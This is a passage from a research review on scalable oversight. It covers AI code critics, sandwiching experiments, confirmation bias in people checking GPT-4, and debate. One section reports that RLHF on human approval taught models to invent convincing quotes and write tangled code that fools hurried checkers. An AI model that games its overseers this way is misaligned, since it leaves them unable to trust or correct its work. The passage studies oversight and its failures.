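A smaller study did ask people to decide whether programs were right. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TROVE*, had language models answer questions about tables by writing short programs. With their method, TroVE, the model builds up a small collection of functions and reuses them for later questions. For example, it might write one function to calculate a rate of change, then call it whenever a question needs it.

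Six people judged programs for 100 questions about tables from Wikipedia. The programs came in three forms:

| Form of the program | Verdicts correct | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|
| Only basic Python operations | 77% | 25.5 |
| New functions written for each question | 88% | 30.7 |
| Functions reused across questions (TroVE) | 87% | 17.5 |

Functions made verdicts more accurate whether or not the model reused them, but only reused functions saved time, probably because people have to read each new function but can recognise one they have already checked. Reusing functions is a way to lower *c* without lowering *d*, as Shlegeris hopes to do.

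The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. On the full set of questions, the small model used in most of the paper's experiments was right only about a fifth of the time, whichever form its programs took. If the programs in the study were right as rarely, someone who rejected them all unread would have been right about 80% of the time, more than the 77% for basic operations. Wang and colleagues do not report these results separately for right and wrong programs, so the extra accuracy could come from catching more errors or from rejecting fewer right answers. The size of the time saving is also uncertain, because the study had only six people and used different programs for each form, although most of the six were fastest with TroVE.

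### From summaries to code

Decompositions leave the person to find the error. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to point errors out by writing critiques of summaries, for instance noting that a summary was inaccurate or left out something important. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Finding the extra flaws may have taken more time.

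McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written for users. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family. To get training programs with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and then rated several critiques of the faulty program. The researchers used these ratings to train a model to predict how highly people would rate a critique, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

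One published example is a function that should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a user could get around this with a similarly named folder, and "/safedir2" would pass the check. It also flagged that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these two issues. A reviewer would have to fix one serious vulnerability and also assess two doubtful comments.

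### Who caught more bugs

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about fifty minutes to write a critique. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them.

On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments when they had no help. Many also didn't know the particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find.

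The difference was smaller for naturally occurring bugs, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 62.8% of the time. These were errors in ChatGPT's code that a person had already noticed, so they were probably easier for people to find than the errors everybody missed. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs. Neither set is a random sample of the bugs in model-written code, so it is hard to say what share CriticGPT or a person would catch in practice.

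In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, change, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments but rarely added any. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than critiques people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than purely human ones.

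In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors preferred critiques written by a person with CriticGPT to those written by an unaided person 60.4% of the time. The paper describes this as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without it 60% of the time, but the figure measures preference between two critiques, not the share of bugs caught or the speed of review.

### Do critiques lead to better verdicts?

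McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people judge solutions to difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had up to 20 minutes to decide which was which without running them. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly.

The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for these programs. They had sampled many programs to find a correct one, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. A stronger critic might have helped, and so might letting people run the code, as Wen's programmers could. Still, a critic that catches many bugs in ordinary code can fail on programs that people find hard to judge, where a supervisor most needs its help.

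Results were more encouraging when a version of CriticGPT looked for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer together with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

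The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed to find something, and those answers were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have believed a false claim from the critic. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the model invented.

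An invented problem can lead to the right verdict. In the temperature example, a checker might wrongly believe the function crashes on an empty list and reject it for that reason. A study that recorded only verdicts would count this as a success, but fixing the imagined crash would leave the real bug in place. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on scalable oversight measures whether judges reach the right verdict, with much less attention to whether they identify the actual flaw. Their datasets include expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution, so researchers can check both.

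### More bugs or fewer false alarms

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include something false. Researchers describe this with *precision*, the share of comments that are correct, and *recall*, the share of bugs that the comments identify.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and raising false alarms without retraining CriticGPT. For each program, they sampled 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest predicted quality plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. A higher bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Teams of people and CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model, because finding out would have meant repeating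 the process for each balance.

A later team at OpenAI had to choose a balance for a product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that comments on pull requests. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw short pieces of code, it can search the whole project and run code, and human evaluations found that this access led to more critical findings and fewer false alarms. The team accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, because programmers soon stop using a reviewer that bothers them with false alarms. They express the value of a comment as

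*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(check) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where each *C* is a cost, either avoided or incurred. Every comment incurs the cost of a check, including the correct ones.

### A worked example in minutes

Suppose it takes a reviewer 4 minutes to check a comment. A correct comment saves 12 minutes of searching for the bug. One false alarm in five fools the reviewer, who then spends 20 minutes changing code that worked, so a false alarm costs an average of 4 minutes on top of the check. If the precision is *π*, the average comment saves

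12*π* − 4 − 4(1 − *π*) = 16*π* − 8 minutes

With these invented figures, comments save time only if more than half of them are correct. The developer could set the critic to report everything it suspects or only what it is fairly sure about:

| Setting | Comments | Correct | Searching saved | Checking | Needless changes | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 4 | 48 min | 40 min | 24 min | −16 min |
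| Only likely bugs | 4 | 3 | 36 min | 16 min | 4 min | +16 min |

The longer list contains one more real bug but takes the reviewer 32 minutes longer overall. The extra time is worth spending if that bug would have exposed customers' passwords, but not if it would have misaligned a button.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would eventually have found every one of these bugs. When the reviewer would have missed a bug, the comment saves no search time. It adds 4 minutes of checking plus the time to repair the bug, but the program ends up better. A critique can therefore be well worth having even when it makes the review slower. McAleese and colleagues don't compare how long people took with and without CriticGPT, so their results are evidence that it makes reviews better, but not that it makes them faster.

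Any large time saving would probably have to come from reading less of the code. Suppose a person reading the whole program catches half of the bugs, and a critic catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, a person who reads everything and also checks the critic's comments catches 80%, while a person who only checks the comments catches at most 60%. Checking only the comments is faster than a full reading and can catch more bugs than the person would alone, but every bug the critic misses stays in the code. The contractors who rarely added anything to CriticGPT's comments may have been doing something closer to checking only the comments.

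### Comments that programmers act on

OpenAI uses its reviewer on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Trębacz and colleagues report how often programmers changed their code after a comment:

| Author of the code | Comments followed by a change |
|---|---|
| Human | 53% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 46% |

On pull requests written entirely by Codex, the reviewer commented on 36%.

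These percentages are not the same as precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about a problem too small to matter, or follow a wrong one without checking it. Codex often helped with the changes, so some authors may have passed comments to it unchecked. If the percentages were equal to precision, then under the invented times above, each comment would save about half a minute on human code and lose about half a minute on Codex's. The real times are unknown, but with precision in this range, even a modest change in the time per check could determine whether the comments save time.

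False alarms matter much less when no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues note that a checker used in training can be over-sensitive, because it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. They therefore advise against using the same checker for both training and human review. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might also learn to write overly cautious code that is harder for people to review.

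They also tested whether checking takes less computation than writing the code. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set while using a small fraction of the computing budget for writing. But the set contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so missing a bug that the earlier reviewer had also missed could not lower its score. As its budget shrank, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. So far, Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, though they say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

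### When people read only some of the changes

Reviewers at Meta have more to read, as they do at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of changes per developer rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed the same, according to the blog post *RADAR at Meta* (2026). With the same total reviewing time, they have about a third less time for each change. Meta's RADAR system sends low-risk changes to automated approval and high-risk ones to people. This depends on recognising which items people need to see, as do the confidence-based methods for combining human and model answers, because a dangerous change that looks low-risk would not reach a human reviewer.

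Even when people look at a change, an AI review without comments may make them less careful. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose 10 in 100 changes contain a serious bug, and the AI reviewer comments on 60% of those and on 30% of the rest. It leaves 67 changes without a comment, and 4 of them contain a serious bug. That is about 6% of the uncommented changes, compared with 10% of all changes, which is still too high to justify merging them unread.

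## Judging the answers of a single unreliable assistant

Researchers have studied how well people can judge a model's answers when the model has more knowledge of the subject than they do. Someone who asks a chatbot about contract law, for example, usually can't test the answer the way a programmer can test a comment on their code by running the program. They can still ask the chatbot what a term means or why the other answer is wrong. In response, the chatbot may correct itself, or it may defend a wrong answer with new arguments.

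### Sandwiching

A study of how well people judge an unreliable assistant needs someone who can say afterwards which answers were right. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called **sandwiching**. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result.

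One of her examples is medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and a lot of nonsense from social media. People without medical training would have to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and with plausible evidence. Doctors would then assess how well this worked. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone supervising a model more capable than all people, except that the doctors can point out their mistakes. The aim is to find a method that works so well that the doctors aren't needed.

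In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. The questions were multiple choice with known answers, so an answer key replaced the experts.

### Better than either alone

The participants answered multiple-choice questions, each with four options, from two sets. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story, but the assistant had the full text. The assistant was a chatbot with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was large for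 2022.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (MMLU) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY), estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant were about ten points more accurate than the best result from the model alone, and much more accurate than people without it. To reach 75.4% on MMLU, they must have correctly answered at least about 43% of the questions the model got wrong when asked directly, even if they kept all its right answers.

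On QuALITY, people had the same five minutes with and without the assistant, so the 28-point gain took no extra human time. Shlegeris would count this as progress in scalable oversight. The MMLU questions had no timer, so that result shows a gain in accuracy but does not measure speed.

For exam questions, some participants said they asked the assistant for definitions and individual facts first and for the answer last, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early on. Some said they asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. For the stories, participants said they asked for a quote and looked it up in the text.

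Still, they trusted the assistant too much. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. The combined vote of four people was wrong on 22 of 100 MMLU questions, and about 16 of those wrong answers had the highest possible confidence score, so a supervisor who double-checked only the uncertain answers would have missed most of the errors.

The study was also very small. Five people worked on each set of questions, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group who had scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They did this because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But these were the people least likely to benefit from the assistant, so excluding them probably made it look more useful.

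### Answering what they know and deferring otherwise

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, checked the transcripts of these conversations to see whether the questioning had helped. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the study with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY.

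This suggests that participants may have simply answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never notices a flaw in the model's output.

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much the strategy could achieve. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To be right 57.2% of the time on their own, they must know about 43 of 100 answers and guess 14 of the other 57 correctly. Suppose also that the model is right 57.2% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer:

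| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person knows the answer** | 25 questions: right | 18 questions: right, because the person ignores the model |
| **Person doesn't know** | 33 questions: right, because the person defers | 24 questions: wrong, because the person defers |

Together they get 76 of 100 questions right, close to the 75.4% in the experiment. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out that people and models tend to know the same things, which would lower the figure, and that asking good questions can improve a model's answers, which would raise it. But the calculation shows that the strategy alone could produce a gain of this size.

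The people contributed only on the 18 questions in the top right cell, where they knew something the model didn't. If a later model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and knows everything the person knows, that cell is empty. The pair then gets 90 questions right, the same as the model alone, and the person accepts all ten of its errors. The strategy therefore provides no oversight of a model that knows more than its supervisor in every respect, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

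But the transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so questioning the assistant may have helped even though longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to question the assistant or not. Recchia and colleagues instead tested whether people could still beat a model when they had little relevant knowledge.

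### Questions that people could hardly answer alone

Researchers chose two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

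Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, and their final answers were right 71% of the time. Always taking the answer the model gave when asked directly would have got 75%. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives enough detail to separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 38%, when a coin flip would be right on half. This implies they were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right.

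Questioning did expose some errors. In 40 of those 72 conversations, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. That is about a fifth of the cases in which the model had been wrong. In another 20 of the 72, the model argued for the right answer this time, so participants could be right by following it.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. As in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but here they did not clearly reduce accuracy when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

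### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in the first experiment could not look anything up. The main experiment gave 106 British freelancers much better conditions. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and did about 20 minutes of web research on each, without using AI tools. They knew that the model, GPT-4, was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave their confidence three times:

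1. after reading the question
2. after reading GPT-4's answer and its reasons
3. after their own research

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also got six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. In one item, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 argued that one option meant "cry" and the other "scream", and suggested looking up both verbs.

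Another ten people did their own research without seeing anything from GPT-4, so this study has a rough baseline for solving from scratch.

| Way of working | Average accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Web research only | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions, then web research | 73% | 6 points |
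| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

Seeing GPT-4's answer made almost no difference to average accuracy, and 20 minutes of research left people no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The comparison with the ten unaided people is imprecise because that group was small and not randomly assigned. Scores also varied more in the unaided group. Always agreeing with GPT-4 would give a score of exactly 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored close to that. Of the ten unaided people, two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 others, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. The model's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

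The suggested questions did not help, and in the first wave of the experiment they slightly lowered accuracy. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the Lojban item, GPT-4 suggested checking whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so the check could not show which was better.

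### More confident in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, whether the answer was right or wrong. The research helped somewhat, since it raised their confidence less for wrong answers, but on average it should have lowered their confidence in those.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some participants described it in their notes. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. A wrong answer to a legal question may include five correct statements about the law and one mistake in applying it. Each correct statement a person confirms makes the whole answer seem more reliable.

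This might not always be a bias. If a source is right 75% of the time and someone starts out trusting it less than that, they can reasonably become more confident after looking for an objection and finding none. But these searches often missed real objections. People in the second wave earned $15 for each correct answer, which almost doubled their pay for that answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

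### What the 2022 study still supports

The new experiments don't refute the older one, because the conditions were very different. In the older experiment, which used MMLU, people and the model were equally accurate on their own, so each could know many things the other didn't. In the new experiments, the model was right 75% of the time and people's first guesses were only slightly better than chance, so they had much less to contribute.

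The strategy of answering what one knows also can't easily explain the QuALITY result, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knew the stories beforehand or had time to read them. The gain probably came instead from the assistant finding a passage and the person checking it against the text. This works only if a source exists and a person can read the relevant part quickly. Someone judging an answer to a surgical question may find the right page and still not understand it.

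Bowman and colleagues aimed only to show that sandwiching was possible with existing models and question sets, and that people could get something useful out of an unreliable assistant. They called chatting with the model a trivial baseline and warned against relying on it with more capable models, partly because participants saw the right answer after every question and so could learn which strategies worked. Supervisors of a more capable model would get no such feedback. The study holds up as a proof of concept, but it does not show that people can catch a model's errors in areas they know nothing about.

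*Confirmation Bias* has narrow limits too. It tested only two simple kinds of help, on questions with two options, with laypeople. Its authors suggest that future methods should have to beat a setup in which the model chooses an answer and argues for it, called open consultancy. (In ordinary consultancy, a baseline for research on debate, the researchers decide which answer the model defends.)

### When training rewards approval

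Nobody had trained these assistants on whether their arguments convinced the participants. But developers often do train models on people's verdicts, using a method called **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF). As with CriticGPT, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

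If people approve some wrong answers, the reward model learns to approve them too, and the original model then gets as much reward for those answers as for right ones. For example, a hurried checker might test the `longest_warm_run` function from the previous section only on lists that end on a cold day. They would approve it, as they would a correct program, but reject a program that crashes on every list. Training on these verdicts teaches the model to avoid the crash but not the hidden error.

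Suppose 50 of a model's 100 programs are right, and people checking in a hurry approve all of those and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 50 right, but people approve 24 of the wrong ones. Total approvals rise from 65 to 74, so the model seems to have improved, although people now accept 48% of its wrong programs instead of 30%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. For two-option questions about QuALITY stories, 35 checkers had three minutes to read a model's answer and argument and consult the story. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could write tests and run the code. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

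The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and once with a reward model that had learned from users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they first watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

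| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, people approved more answers after training, even though the answers were rarely more correct. The two columns on the right cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the difference. With the first story reward, people did worse than chance, giving the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time.

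The checkers had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on stories both times. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In the earlier formula, *c* rose a little while *d* fell from about 70% to 52%.

Before training, the story model often switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through, so people noticed that something was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotes and statistics more convincing. This is worrying because the people who caught GPT-3.5's errors had mostly done so by finding contradictions. The trained programming model wrote longer, more tangled functions and fewer small ones, although splitting programs into parts had made them easier to repair. One of its programs passed every test a checker wrote but only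 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the checker's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of seeming correct. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This supports the explanation that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem. Kirchner's prover-verifier training changes the reward in another way, by rewarding a model for solutions that a weaker checker can judge correctly.

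### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that the training was unrealistic. During training, the story model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, about a tenth of the average length. For more than 85% of the questions, this was not enough to find the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The story model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward didn't encourage it to say when it couldn't answer.

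They repeated the training with general preferences but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly improved. Giving the right answer seems to have been an effective way to earn the reward once the model could find it.

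According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing text as realistic, because people with little time can't read long sources either. That is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for hurried people. It is less convincing for the model that writes the answers, since a developer who found that it was missing most of the story would fix this. But a developer can't fix the problem in the same way when a question is too hard for the model. A convincing guess may then still be the model's best way to earn approval, and people are least able to check answers to such questions.

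The programming result seems less vulnerable to the criticism. The code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the reward deliberately imitated how people had checked programs. However, a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training.

They also accept that rewarding human approval can in principle teach a model to mislead people, and doubt only whether this experiment shows how much that happens in ordinary training. They did not repeat the test with human checkers. The repaired story model was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and people might catch those errors more or less often than the untrained model's. If they caught fewer, training would have raised *p* but lowered *d*, and a developer who measured only accuracy would see only the improvement.

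## Debate with human and model judges

People who checked a misleading model's answers heard only from that model and had to find its mistakes themselves. Debate adds a second AI that has an incentive to point them out. The two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model standing in for a person.

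### From a shown answer to a debate

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, give an example about Si Pond, a famous space pilot in a science fiction story. What shows that Si is humble? One option is that he doesn't expect people at the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar, to treat him as a celebrity. The other is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The Kudos Room is the right answer, but suppose a model argues for the banquet to a judge who hasn't read the story:

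| Arrangement | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Shown answer | The banquet |
| Answer with reasons | The banquet, because Si doesn't care for status symbols like gold watches |
| Consultancy | The same, and the judge can ask what Si did at the banquet |
| Critique | The answer and reasons, plus an objection that Si wanted a more tangible reward, so he was disappointed, not humble |
| Debate | All of this, plus a case for the Kudos Room and replies from both sides |

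An answer shown without reasons is a single claim. An answer with reasons is a one-turn consultancy, in which the model argues for its answer once. Fact-checkers who read ChatGPT's explanation of a claim were using this format. A critique, such as CriticGPT's comments on code, adds an opposing side, and a debate lets both sides reply. The "debate" display in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study showed two opposing cases but no replies.

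In most consultancy experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. The judge knows this and can't simply defer.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human picks one winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, liars usually lose, and training should teach both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

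In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's verdict might change after each statement, so the debate should continue until neither side can change it. Full arguments are long mostly because they branch, but a debate follows only one branch, so this judge never hears about beaches or the weather. If both debaters are good, that branch is informative, because each would have taken a better one if it existed.

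Suppose Alice says in a debate that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes below 16.

| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
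|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice is committed to saying that 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and she loses. She couldn't avoid this, because the counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so a false total requires a false count in at least one half. If Bob disputed a correct count instead, Alice could answer truthfully at every step and win. For numbers up to a million, the judge needs to check about twenty sums and one number, instead of a million numbers.

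### The analogy with interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover whom it doesn't trust. Irving and colleagues make a similar comparison with the classes into which computer scientists sort problems by difficulty. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* and ask which problems it could settle:

| What the judge hears | Problems it can settle |
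|---|---|
| Only the question | P, problems it can solve quickly |
| A proposed answer | NP, problems whose answers it can check quickly, such as sudoku |
| An answer and one objection | Σ₂P, a larger class |
| A debate that can be longer for bigger questions | PSPACE, problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes |

For an answer and one objection, the condition for Alice to win is

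∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is a statement *x* about the question *q* such that, for every objection *y* Bob raises, the judge accepts *x*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Finding perfect moves in Go with a limit on the number of turns is a problem in PSPACE. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score after two champions have finished the game.

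The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. It also sets no limit on how much work the honest debater has to do. To dispute the right half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side in the original scheme might need to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed versions in which a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

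A debate about Si could narrow to a single sentence about the gold watch, and the judge would read that instead of a story of about 5,000 words. But deciding whether the sentence shows humility, unlike deciding whether 15 is prime, can't be done by following a rule. The evidence may also consist of several weak hints that are persuasive only when combined. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and they worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

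### Where debate differs from checking

Unlike checking by one person, debate works only if the debaters have opposed incentives. If both models earned a reward whenever the judge approved the banquet answer, neither would have a reason to mention the Kudos Room.

The judge also only has to choose a winner, not correct an answer, so the time for a fix, *f*, drops out of the formula. In open questions, however, both debaters could be wrong, and the judge would then be choosing between two wrong answers.

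Irving and colleagues intended people to judge debates during training, after which the model can answer without a debate. They suggest that a reward model judge most of the training debates. The human time needed would then depend on how many human verdicts the reward model has to learn from, not on how many answers people later use.

The original paper included only one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, argued for different digits by revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a third program that couldn't see the rest of the image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Accuracy after a debate was only 74.4% if the lying program didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start, because the honest program then had more than one false answer to refute.

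### Early experiments with people

Parrish and colleagues tested debate with human judges, using questions about the short stories in QuALITY. Fourteen writers produced almost 3,000 short arguments, half of them for wrong answers, and chose up to three supporting passages for each. Then 194 online workers chose between two answers. They had 90 seconds with the full story and saw either nothing else, the passages for both answers, or the passages and the arguments.

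Workers were least accurate with only the story, and took a median of 69 seconds. They were most accurate with the passages, which also cut the median to 54 seconds. Including the arguments as well added three seconds and didn't improve accuracy. The fact-checking experiments also found that evidence helped people more than an interpretation of it.

The arguments did not respond to each other, so nobody pointed out what was wrong with the false one. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

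### Debate against consultancy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, obtained the first clearly positive result with human judges. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. The judges could not see the story, only what the debaters or consultants wrote, including short quotes that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which took a few points off the judge's score.

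| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds, human experts | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted, human experts | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's accuracy, GPT-4 as the expert | 78% | 80% |

Judges in Michael and colleagues' study had only about a tenth less to read in a debate than in a consultancy. The researchers say debates were 68% as long, which matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round, compared with a consultant's 1,000. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy. The researchers don't report times in minutes, but the saving in human time may have been small.

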